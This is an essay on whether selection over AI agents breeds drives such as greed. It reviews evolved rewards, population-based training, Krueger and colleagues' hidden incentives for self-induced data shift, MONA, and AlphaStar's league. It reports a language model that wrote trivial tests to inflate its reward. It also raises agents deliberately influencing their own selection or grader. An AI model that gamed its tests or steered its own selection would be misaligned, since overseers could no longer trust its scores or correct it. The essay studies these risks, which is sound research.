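The agent rewarded for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It planned with a model of the world that had no memory of which corridors it had just checked, so it expected worms where it had found them before and got stuck. The agent that ate the most had a reward function that gave novelty nearly seven times the weight of food, which kept it searching, even though exploration was only a means to eating.

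The extra reward made up for the agent's limitations. A reward for fitness alone would have been enough if the agent had had a good enough learning method and a long enough life in a stable environment. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that a creature with a full understanding of the world would do best by maximising its descendants, and that real creatures evolved to value eating and sex only because they lack that understanding.

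This suggests that selection is less likely to give drives to very capable AI systems. Such a system could work out for itself that it needs resources, as instrumental convergence predicts, so a separate reward for them would add little to its fitness. There is more reason to expect evolved drives in systems that learn well but plan badly.

The experiments are limited as evidence about evolution because the researchers searched for the best reward directly, without a population that inherited anything. They showed what selection would favour, but not whether an evolving population would find it.

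### Evolved rewards in games with shared resources

An evolved reward for behavior that raises fitness need not be selfish. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) tested this with two games in which five agents collected apples worth one point each. In Harvest, apples regrow only if other apples remain nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply. In Cleanup, apples stop growing when a nearby water source fills with waste. Clearing the waste earns no points and takes time away from picking.

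Agents could also give up one point to take 50 away from another player. Each agent's total reward was its points plus an internal reward, which a tiny neural network calculated from how well every player had recently done. Population-based training evolved the weights of this network in a population of 50 agents.

The outcome depended on how the researchers grouped the agents and what they selected for:

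| Internal reward | Grouping | Selection of internal reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | – | About 0 points per group in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| One per agent | Random | Own score | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent | Cooperators with cooperators | Own score | Very high scores in both |
| Shared by all five | Random | Group's total score | As good as grouping cooperators together |

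An invented example shows why grouping matters. Suppose an agent that cleans gives up 4 apples and makes 10 more grow, which all five players share equally. It gets 2 back, for a net loss of 2. In random groups, cleaners and non-cleaners benefit equally, on average, from other agents' cleaning, so cleaners end up 2 apples behind and leave fewer copies. If cleaners play only with cleaners, each receives 10 apples and gives up 4, a gain of 6, while agents in groups without cleaners gain nothing. The covariance between cleaning and fitness in the Price equation is now positive instead of negative, even though each cleaner still gives up 4 apples.

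When Wang and colleagues grouped cooperators but gave them no internal reward, the agents did no better than the baseline. To improve, the agents needed both the grouping and a reward that could depend on how others were doing.

In the version with a shared reward, selection worked at two levels. Each agent's network spread according to that agent's own score, while the reward networks were a separate population that spread according to the whole group's score. A reward network that led all five agents to over-pick would have spread less than one that led them to hold back. The reward networks that evolved for Cleanup were simple, and the researchers interpret them as making other agents' success rewarding. Those for Harvest were more complex, perhaps because agents also had to discourage over-picking.

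These results are good evidence that selection doesn't always produce greed, but they also show how easily it can. The cooperative outcomes required the researchers to supply either a matchmaker that could measure cooperation accurately or a rule that judged rewards by the group's total. Random grouping with individual scores, the simplest design and the one an engineer might choose without much thought, mostly produced selfish rewards in these games.

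### Whether people chose the drives

A defender of the anthropomorphism objection could reply that people wrote the list of events that could become rewarding, so evolution only adjusted drives the designers had already built in. This is largely right about Capture the Flag. The designers set the sign of all 13 weights, and mutation changed a weight by 20% of its current value, so evolution could strengthen or weaken a reward but could not turn it into a penalty or add a new event to the list.

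The reply is weaker against the other experiments. Singh and colleagues let the reward for an open box be positive or negative, although they included the state of the boxes because they expected it to matter. In the apple games, mutation added or subtracted a fixed amount, so the weights could change sign.

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, went further by removing the score. They simulated up to 450 prey and 50 predators, which gained energy by eating and used it by moving. Animals with more energy were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Nobody ranked them or chose which to copy, so this was ecosystem selection. Each newborn inherited four reward weights, for eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators, but had to learn its behaviour from scratch. The weights began close to zero and could become positive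 or negative as they evolved.

Over five runs, each with nearly 500 generations of prey, both species evolved a strong reward for eating. The researchers had specified only that food supplied energy, not that it was rewarding. Prey often evolved a penalty for seeing predators, which works like fear, and the penalty was larger when predators were better hunters. But in two runs, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators and a strong reward for seeing other prey. The researchers suggest that living in groups had made individual fear less necessary. When food was scarcer, the reward for company became more negative.

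People still chose the four things that could be rewarding, which limited the drives that could evolve. Natural selection is limited too, since an animal can't evolve a liking for something its nervous system can't detect. Such limits don't rule out a role for evolution in producing the drives that did emerge.

Recent systems let language models write the reward functions, though people still set the task in most of them. In *RF-Agent* (2026), a model reads the code of several reward functions and their training results, then combines their best components to raise the task score. *R^2E* (2026) divides a similar search between specialised roles, including an "Explorer" that tries unfamiliar kinds of reward and a "Guardian" that refines and stabilises them.

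*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a system with no set task. Each member of its population is a reward program paired with an agent trained on it. The system scores every agent under every reward program. A pair survives only if its agent does better on its own reward than every other agent in the population, and better than random play. One language model then picks parents and suggests changes, and another writes the new reward programs. New agents start untrained, so a child inherits ideas from its parents' code but none of their skills.

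In a simulated two-legged runner, the process produced a reward for galloping backwards. In a card-handling environment with no built-in goal, it produced puzzles about spacing and prime numbers. At one point, a single agent became good enough at several of these puzzles to eliminate the specialists, and the population shrank until the language models had written new puzzles. On ten card tasks not used in the evolution, a controller that switched between 15 of the evolved agents won about 62% of comparisons with agents trained for each task, with half as much task training.

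The survival rule favours goals that an agent can learn quickly and that its rivals achieve less well. It does not particularly favour gathering resources, and all the experiments were in small simulations. Still, Bolouri and colleagues warn that outside such settings the method could produce unintended goals or reduce human oversight, and they recommend human approval before any real-world use. With Habitats, people no longer choose the individual rewards, but they still choose the rule that decides which ones survive.

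## Tests of whether learners influence their own selection

People who write a survival rule can't always foresee what it will favour, because the systems they score may be able to change the scoring conditions. Suppose a news site scores its recommender on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The recommender can become more accurate by learning more about users' tastes, but its accuracy will also rise if its recommendations drive away the people whose clicks are hard to predict.

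In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests of when a learning system begins to raise its score by changing its own data. They found that adding population-based training could be enough to cause this, even when the reward and the measure of success stayed the same. The idea goes back to their 2019 workshop paper with Shane Legg, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*.

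Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data an algorithm receives that its own behaviour causes. If a crash-prediction system trained in summer is used on snowy winter roads, the data shift, but the system did not cause the change. If its warnings prevent crashes, it causes a beneficial shift. Self-caused shifts can also be harmful. Krueger and colleagues mention a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Those patients had done well because doctors treated them more aggressively, so a hospital that used the prediction to treat them less would have made it false.

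### Present, hidden and revealed incentives

An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is *revealed* to a learner that, with unlimited capacity and training, would learn to act on it more often than chance, and *hidden* from a learner that would not. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of too small a network, too little training or bad luck.

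Engineers routinely hide incentives from models. A model would score better on its final test if it had memorised the answers, so engineers keep the test questions out of its training data. Some kinds of training give a model no incentive to influence future data. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls the training of language models on existing text "consequence-blind", because nothing the model does can change the text. This is no longer true once models train on text that AI systems have written.

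If a learner can affect its future data, an obvious way to hide its incentive to do so is to make it short-sighted. The benefits of influencing future data come only later, so a learner that gets credit only for its present reward should ignore them. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this protection still works when training includes an outer loop.

### A game against one's past self

Their reinforcement learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do best together by cooperating but each gains by defecting. Here the learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

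| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the learner 1/2 more in the current round, whatever it did in the previous one, but cooperating raises its reward in the next round by 1. A learner that cooperates with probability c earns (c − 1)/2 a round on average, which ranges from −1/2 if it always defects to 0 if it always cooperates.

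The learner is a single number, θ, which a formula turns into a probability of defecting. It has no inputs, so it can't observe its last move. The inner loop is REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, set to give future rewards no weight. This should teach the learner to defect, and a learner that defects passes the test. Cooperating fails the test, despite its favourable name, because here it means giving up present reward to improve future conditions, which the designers were trying to prevent.

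The outer loop is population-based training, which tunes the learning rate and ranks the learners by their reward in the final round of each interval.

Suppose one learner cooperates 90% of the time and another 10%. The first earns −0.05 on average and the second −0.45, so the program will tend to copy the first over the second. Meanwhile, each learner's own training pushes it towards defecting. In the Price equation, the selection term for cooperation is positive and the transmission term is negative, so average cooperation rises only if the selection term is larger in magnitude.

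### What the outer loop changed

Krueger and colleagues found that learners almost always came to defect without an outer loop, but often came to cooperate under population-based training when the population was large and copying was frequent. Cooperation became more common as they increased the population from 10 to 100 to 1,000 learners and shortened the interval between copying steps.

Short intervals give the inner loop less time to undo each round of copying. Large populations are more likely to contain an extreme cooperator. The starting values of θ came from a standard normal distribution, so the most cooperative of ten learners typically begins by cooperating about 82% of the time, and the most cooperative of a thousand about 96%. REINFORCE also changes θ more slowly when one action is nearly certain, so at the same learning rate it would initially move the 96% cooperator's θ toward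 defection about a quarter as fast as the 82% cooperator's.

Cooperation appeared even at an interval of one round, when the outer loop compares only single rewards. This can happen because each reward depends on the learner's previous move as well as its present one. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, which tends to raise its reward.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that have no inner loop. All of them cooperate until agent A switches to defecting. After each round, the program copies one of the best agents over one of the worst. The paper works through the first two rounds, and the later rounds follow from the same rules.

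| Round | A | B | C, D and E | Copying after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | A over B |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | B over A (no change) |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | C over A |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | C over A (no change) |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | C over B |
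| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | C over B (no change) |
| 7 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | |

Defecting spreads to one more agent and then dies out. A new defector benefits for one round from the cooperation before it, and after that its own defections lower its reward below that of every other agent.

An outer loop can also reveal the incentive by adding up rewards over a longer period. To test this, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE algorithm that maximised total reward over the interval. Cooperation now appeared only when the interval was longer than one round, as expected if the longer period was responsible.

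The other test used supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict known answers. In each round, the learner predicts two random numbers, both with mean 0. The first has variance σ² and the second has variance 1. However, the first number is exactly 0 in the round after the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second. The loss is the squared error.

The best prediction for the current round is 0 for both numbers, with an expected total error of 1 + σ². A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number raises its error on that number from 1 to about 1.25, but its error on the first falls from σ² to 0. Over many rounds, this lowers the total error whenever σ² is more than about 0.25. Gradient descent keeps pulling the second prediction back towards 0 because it ignores the effect on the next round. Ordinary learners passed this test, but large populations with an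 outer loop often failed it.

### Influence without a plan

The game is good evidence that selection can favour influence over future conditions without any learner planning it. Each learner is a single number with no inputs, so it can't plan or represent the next round, the other learners or the copying. Cooperation spread because cooperators were in better conditions when the program compared scores.

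This influence on selection is unintentional, but an agent that understood how its training worked could also influence selection deliberately. OpenAI discusses this possibility for models that represent their grader, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses it for models that want to be selected.

Blind influence is less flexible. A tendency to cooperate could persist after it stopped helping, as could the evolved reward for tagging in Capture the Flag.

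The experiments did not include resources to gather, but gathering often has the same structure as cooperating with oneself, with a cost now and better conditions later. If "cooperate" meant storing fuel for the next round and the rewards were the same, selection would favour storing fuel. The outer loop could then bring back stockpiling that a designer had relied on short-sighted rewards to prevent.

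Population-based training appears short-sighted when it lowers learning rates too early, but in this game it makes learners act more far-sightedly than their own reward does. These results are compatible because the inner loop in this game optimizes only for the present round, while the outer loop also accounts for later rounds, but only up to the point when it compares scores.

### Q-learning, which can fail by itself

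A learner can fail the game even without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues gave future rewards no weight and made the agent explore 10% of the time.

If the previous round were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, regardless of the agent's current action, the agent's estimates would be the column averages of the reward table, 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so it would defect. But an agent that usually repeats its last action estimates the reward for cooperating mostly from rounds that follow cooperation, where cooperating pays 0, and the reward for defecting mostly from rounds that follow defection, where defecting pays −1/2.

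In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs, which included those five, it failed to learn to defect in ten, and the failures persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. However, they had made failure more likely by setting the previous move to cooperation and giving the agent one artificial memory of defecting twice and earning −1/2. Without starting conditions like these, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that Q-learning can reveal the incentive, but it provides little evidence of how often this would happen in practice.

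In the failing runs, the estimates for the two actions both stayed near −0.07. A theorem by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), helps explain why these runs did not settle. It covers agents that learn the value of each action when rewards also depend on the agent's policy, meaning how likely it is to choose each action. If such an agent explores enough and its policy settles, it must settle on a *ratifiable* policy, one in which every action the agent might choose is at least as good as any alternative, given that the agent follows that policy.

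For a learner in the game that cooperates with probability c, defecting earns c − 1/2 on average and cooperating earns c − 1. Defecting is better for every c, so constant defection is the only ratifiable policy. An agent that cooperates 85% of the time cannot have settled. When it explores by defecting, it usually earns 1/2, and the estimate for defecting rises until the agent switches. A run of defections then earns −1/2 each time, which pulls the estimate down again and sends the agent back to cooperating. (The theorem assumes that the agent eventually stops taking actions it rates as inferior, whereas this one explored at a constant rate, so the fit is not exact.)

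In an example from Bell and colleagues, drivers who know that self-driving cars are timid cut in front of them more often, so a careful manoeuvre works less well for a car known to be careful. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds on their work and argues for agents that evaluate whole policies more directly, instead of learning the value of each action as if the environment were fixed.

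Population-based training also evaluates whole policies, since it copies or discards a learner with all its tendencies. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay about short-sighted agents, argues that this kind of selection might teach reward-seeking agents to collude, whereas policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which reinforce actions, should teach them to defect against each other.

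### A simulated news site

To try the idea in a setting closer to real use, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each round went as follows:

1. A user arrives. The more loyal a type of user is to the site, the more often one of them turns up.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, chooses the article at the top of the page.
3. The user clicks an article, with a probability that depends on that type's interests.
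4. That type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that kind of article grows.

The recommender could change both who visited and what visitors liked, but its inner loop trained it only to predict clicks. Every ten rounds, the outer loop compared the accuracy of 20 learners and replaced the worst networks with copies of the best, without changing hyperparameters. The experiment included 20 trials with copying and 20 without, using the same random seeds.

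Copying made the recommenders more accurate, and they reached a given accuracy sooner. Users' interests also drifted earlier, faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred rounds, a single type of user had typically taken over the site.

Accurate recommenders might change their users more anyway, because people who like the top article become more loyal. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared learners at the same level of accuracy. Learners in the copying population caused less change than ordinary ones below about 60% accuracy, and more change only above that level. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that the outer loop reveals. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) similarly suggests that stronger policies may induce larger shifts in environments that react to whatever is deployed in them.

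This is weaker evidence than the game provides. The researchers built the shifts into the simulation, and the pattern held only when all types of user started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests. Each learner also had its own copy of the site, where its recommendations changed the users. The outer loop was therefore soon comparing scores from different audiences, each partly shaped by the learner being scored.

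Real recommenders shape the data they learn from. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, describes how a system that rarely shows someone a category of content gets little evidence about whether they would like it. If the platform temporarily shows more of that category, the system can learn from the responses and change its recommendations after the campaign ends. This establishes a feedback loop between recommendations and data, but it doesn't show that an outer loop selects for recommenders that exploit it.

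### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. Each learner starts in its own copy of the environment and moves to another after every round. In the game, a learner that cooperates still gives up 1/2, but the learner that arrives next collects the benefit of 1. Population-based training ranks learners against one another, so helping a rival lowers the cooperator's chance of being copied. If there are more learners than rounds between score comparisons, no learner returns to an environment it has improved before the next comparison.

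Swapping reduced cooperation in the game to nearly the level of ordinary learners, and it also worked in the supervised test. With swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. The main exception was a population of ten learners with an interval of one round, where cooperation still reached up to 20%. Luck may partly explain this. With swapping, a learner's reward depends more on what the previous occupant did, which is worth 1, than on its own choice, which is worth 1/2. A cooperator can therefore do well by following another cooperator, and a few lucky copies have a large effect in a population of ten.

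On the simulated news site, swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift in users when combined with population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. Copies of the game always stay similar because only the last move can differ, but the news sites became less alike as their users changed, so the best recommendations for one could be wrong for the next. Real platforms would add another difficulty, since the method assumes that the copies do not affect one another, and users of one version of a site can talk to users of another.

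### Short-sighted training as a safeguard

Later work has used short-sighted training deliberately. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed *MONA*, a Google DeepMind method, to stop agents from using one step to set up an undeserved reward at a later one. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first step earned a reward if the tests were valid and correct, regardless of how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on a separate set of good tests.

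MONA rewards each step for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, and gives it no credit for what actually happens afterwards. Over ten runs, models trained this way earned less measured reward than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but did much better on the separate tests. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that, when choosing an action, a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current state and the reward for that action, but not any later state or reward. An agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all of them.

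An agent trained with MONA can still gain by misleading the overseer about a single action, and planned cheating can return if the overseer's approval depends on actual outcomes. MONA agents also won't learn excellent strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise as good, which is partly why the researchers do not recommend the method for 2025 systems.

The proof covers the reward for each action within one agent's training, but not an outer loop that selects among agents. If a program ranked several MONA agents by total score and copied the best, it could favour agents whose early steps happened to make later rewards easier to get, just as population-based training favoured cooperators in the game. Picking the best of several models by hand is much weaker selection than copying after every step, but it could still have this effect, even if each model was trained with a short-sighted reward.

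## AlphaStar's league of exploiters

In population-based training, a copy of a better agent replaces a losing one. AlphaStar, the program DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league that kept losing agents and used them as opponents. Competition amounts to selection only if the winners leave more copies, so the weeks AlphaStar's agents spent competing with one another look a lot like evolution but don't by themselves show selection.

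In a standard game of StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers, which gather resources for buildings, fighters and new technology. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) and sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Every strategy loses to some other strategy, which is a problem for the simplest way of training an agent.

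### Why self-play can go round in circles

In self-play, an agent improves by playing against its current self. Chess and Go programs reached superhuman strength this way. DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar* uses rock-paper-scissors to illustrate how self-play can fail. An agent that mostly plays rock learns to beat itself by switching to paper, then to scissors, and eventually back to rock. Each new version beats the one before, but the agent makes no progress because it keeps forgetting how to beat older versions.

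Fictitious self-play trains the agent against an equal mixture of all its past versions. Suppose the first version plays rock, and each later version plays the best reply to the mixture so far, switching moves if two are tied. The versions then play rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock and so on. The moves still repeat in the same order, but each new version changes the mixture less than the last, and each move's share approaches one third. No opponent can expect to beat that mixture, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. In any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture converges on such an equilibrium.

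In StarCraft, fictitious self-play wastes many games on old versions that the agent already beats almost every time. DeepMind's answer was to choose harder opponents more often. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, compared four training schemes in a simplified setting with one map and one race:

| Opponents in training | Elo against test agents | Lowest win rate against past versions |
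|---|---|---|
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current self, half hardest past players | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced an agent almost as strong as the best one, but that agent typically lost more often than it won against at least one of its predecessors. The half-and-half scheme kept the speed of self-play without the agent forgetting how to beat earlier versions of itself.

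### The January 2019 league

DeepMind built two versions of the league. Its January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, describes the earlier one, which ran for 14 days. At each iteration, new competitors branched off from existing ones, and the originals stopped learning but stayed available as opponents. Each competitor had its own objective, which changed during training. One might have to beat a single rival, while another had to beat a range of rivals and build more of a particular kind of unit.

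Early in the league, quick and risky attacks did well, but later competitors learned to survive them, and strategies that built a stronger economy took over. The final AlphaStar was a group of competitors drawn from the league's Nash equilibrium, the mixture that is hardest to exploit. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. However, it could see all visible units on the map at once, and MaNa later beat a prototype that had to move a camera as humans do.

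Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius (2019) argued that AlphaStar's training system was an evolutionary algorithm because it used Lamarckian inheritance, evolved competitors against one another, and deliberately searched for a variety of good strategies. The January league had variation and inheritance, since each branch started with everything its parent had learned, but DeepMind did not explain how it chose which competitors to branch from. The league also met Lewontin's third condition, differential fitness, if DeepMind branched from strong competitors more often, but not if it branched from all of them equally often.

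### Main agents and exploiters

The version that Vinyals and colleagues published in *Nature* in October 2019 gave each agent a fixed role. It trained 12 agents at a time: three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters, divided equally among the three races. The main agents had to play well against every opponent, while the exploiters only had to find weaknesses in other agents, even if their own strategies were easy to beat. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player train by exposing the player's flaws.

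All 12 agents started from networks trained to imitate human play in 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone produced a player better than 84% of ranked humans. The agents then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and a penalty for straying too far from human-like play. The main agents also sometimes earned rewards for following a build order taken from a human game. The human data mattered a great deal, as an agent trained without any of it in the simplified setting reached an Elo of only 149.

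The league's rule for choosing opponents is prioritised fictitious self-play. Let p be the agent's estimated chance of beating a given frozen player. The program gives that player a weight f(p) and picks it with probability

f(p) / (sum of f over all the candidates)

The usual choice is f(p) = (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives no games to an opponent that the agent always beats. A larger k concentrates games on the hardest opponents. With k = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. They add up to 1.07, so the hardest opponent gets 0.81/1.07, or 76%, of the games.

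The alternative is f(p) = p(1 − p), which favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. The program used it for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling, because an agent learns little from losing every game. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, uses the first formula with k = ½, which is much gentler. The shares of games come out as follows:

| Chance of winning | Equal shares | (1 − p)^½ | (1 − p)² | p(1 − p) |
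|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 16% | 1% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 36% | 23% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 48% | 76% | 21% |

The weighting matters most when a rare strategy works. Suppose one frozen player out of 900 has found a trick the main agent cannot stop. If all players were equally likely to be chosen, the agent would meet that player about once in 900 games, and ignoring the trick would barely lower its win rate. The weighted rule keeps pairing the two until the agent learns a defence.

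A main agent spent 35% of its games on self-play, 50% on past players chosen by difficulty, and 15% on past main exploiters and old main agents it could no longer beat. League exploiters played against past players from the whole league. Main exploiters played against the current main agents, but when they were winning less than 20% of games, they spent part of their time playing older versions of the main agents.

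### Freezing and resetting

The program regularly saved a frozen copy of each agent as a new player in the league. What happened to the agent itself depended on its role:

| Role | When the program freezes a copy | What happens to the agent next |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Every 2 billion steps | It keeps learning |
| League exploiter | When it beats every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | A 25% chance of a reset |
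| Main exploiter | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always a reset |

A reset returned an exploiter to the human-imitating network, so it lost everything it had learned in the league. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong et al., 2020) calculates from the published figures that a main exploiter had about a day before its reset and a league exploiter about two days on average. The resets were meant to encourage variety, since an exploiter that starts afresh may find a different weakness.

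After 44 days, the league held almost 900 frozen players. The final main agents played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official server, with a human-like camera and limits on how fast they could act. They placed above 99.8% of ranked human players and reached Grandmaster, the top level, with all three races.

Vinyals and colleagues also tested how much the exploiters contributed. In the simplified setting, a league of main agents alone produced an Elo of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The gain was larger on a measure of how well a whole league does against a rival league when both use their best mixture of players. That measure rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%. Han and colleagues suspect that the main agents would have gained about as much without league exploiters if they had played the same number of extra games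 against their own past versions, but they did not test this on AlphaStar.

The league's frozen players formed about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A usually beat B, B usually beat C and C usually beat A, that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that consisted entirely of main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so the main agents kept improving, while the exploiters cycled through strategies for them to train against.

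### Whether the league is selection

The 12 learners differed in weights, race and role. The differences in weights came from learning, not random mutation, and the designers fixed the roles.

Main agents kept their weights for all 44 days. League exploiters kept theirs three times out of four, and main exploiters never did. The league left out the central step of population-based training, in which an agent receives the weights of a more successful one.

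People wrote the reward and the rules for choosing opponents, but the agents largely determined how hard the test was. If an exploiter discovered a new attack, the main agents had to face it, and once they learned to stop it, later exploiters had to find another. The agents' influence on the test was stronger than in the Capture the Flag population because the exploiters were included for that purpose. But this influence could not help an agent spread, because no agent's survival depended on its results.

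From one freeze to the next, each of the three main agents continues from its own weights whether it wins or loses, so each leaves exactly one successor. Because w is the same for all three, its covariance with any trait in the Price equation is zero, and the whole change in the population is the transmission term, which here means learning by gradient descent. The main exploiters leave no successors, however well they do. For league exploiters, success could even be a slight disadvantage. An exploiter that reaches 70% early also faces its 25% chance of a reset early, so a successful line will tend to lose its weights sooner than an unsuccessful one.

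A frozen player that often beats the main agents plays them more, so it has more influence on what they learn, but it never learns or produces a copy. Losing exploiters also enter the league when they reach their time limit.

By Lewontin's conditions, then, the *Nature* league did not select among its learners. It was a curriculum whose structure people designed, and the agents supplied its contents by learning to beat one another. This mildly supports the anthropomorphism objection, because one of the most famous cases of AI agents competing is not a case of AI agents evolving. It gives less support to the view that aggression needs evolution. The exploiters came to specialize in other agents' weaknesses within a day or two because their designers gave them those opponents and rewarded them for winning. Gathering minerals is part of winning StarCraft, so the agents' skill at it is weak evidence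 of greed.

### Putting inheritance back

Han and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent tried to reproduce the league with 288 graphics processors, far less computing power than DeepMind had used, but a faithful copy failed. Giving exploiters as many training steps as AlphaStar's would have taken over ten days per period. With shorter periods, the exploiters could not catch up with the main agent, because they restarted from the human-imitating network each time while the main agent trained continuously.

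Part of the solution was to start some exploiters from earlier ones. When an "evolutionary exploiter" finishes a period, its successor starts from whichever past evolutionary exploiter has the best win rate against the main agent. A second kind, the "adaptive evolutionary exploiter", starts from the latest member of the family line whose win rate is closest to 50%, among lines with win rates between 20% and 50%.

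These exploiters meet Lewontin's conditions. They differ, the differences determine which leave successors, and the successors inherit the weights. Skill at beating one particular opponent spreads, which is as close to direct selection for exploiting another agent as any case so far. But when the periods were too short, several strong exploiters with similar strategies joined the league in quick succession and disrupted the main agent's learning. The adaptive kind was meant to be less disruptive, by supplying opponents strong enough for the main agent to learn from without being overwhelmed.

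The main agent trained for 33 days. It beat one expert player 5–0 after about 8 days, a stronger one 5–0 after 26 days and another 4–1 at the end. The researchers made several other changes, including hand-written rules to guide exploration, so these results do not show how much inheritance contributed.

### Weaknesses that the league missed

AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, so people could not study its games and prepare for a rematch. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that its ranking therefore does not measure how well it would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it.

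In 2023 another Tencent team, Huang, Wu and colleagues, published *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. They reviewed recordings of those games and found that some Grandmaster players had beaten AlphaStar easily with unusual strategies. One was the cannon rush, in which a player builds defensive cannons close to the enemy base very early in the game. AlphaStar rarely sent units to scout, so it often reacted too late. When the team rebuilt the league, they found that the exploiters became less and less effective as training went on. The main agents had become strong enough that an exploiter searching freely from a human-like starting point seldom found the weaknesses they still had.

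Huang and colleagues gave each new exploiter a build order. Some got build orders that the main agent already won with, and started from the main agent's latest weights so they could look for flaws in the details of its play. Others got build orders that the main agent had barely explored, and started from the human-imitating network. Exploiters in the first group inherit a great deal, but all from the same parent, so there is still no selection between parents.

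The team also trained agents to predict what the opponent was doing and rewarded scouting that improved the prediction. After five days of training, the rebuilt AlphaStar won 6% of games against its toughest opponent among the other trained agents. The new exploiters alone raised this to 21%, and adding prediction and scouting raised it to 50%. After ten days, the full method won at least 44% of games against every player from either league, while the rebuilt AlphaStar won 1% against its toughest opponent.

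Three professionals then played 20 games each against an agent that had trained for 50 days. It led all of them at first, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played, and it finished 12–8 against one and 10–10 against the other two. The win rate of DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents had fallen in a similar way when two testers practised against them on an unchanging map.

No league has closed this gap entirely. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents trained with several methods by freezing each one and training a new exploiter against it. League training made agents more robust, but every agent eventually lost more than half of its games to its exploiter.

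Simpler leagues have remained useful. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a racing agent races its own past versions 75% of the time and otherwise races opponents drawn from a fixed set of 20. Four of these were trained only to drive fast laps and do not react to other racers. The league has no exploiters and does not copy winners, so it is even more clearly a curriculum than AlphaStar's league is.

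### Self-play for language models

Researchers have recently applied the same ideas to language models, mostly without a population. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained a model to play both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. The model's average score on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the games included none of the tests' questions. Training the model to imitate 25,000 expert games instead raised the average only to 39.7%. Training against a fixed opponent also worked less well, because the model learned to exploit that opponent's habits.

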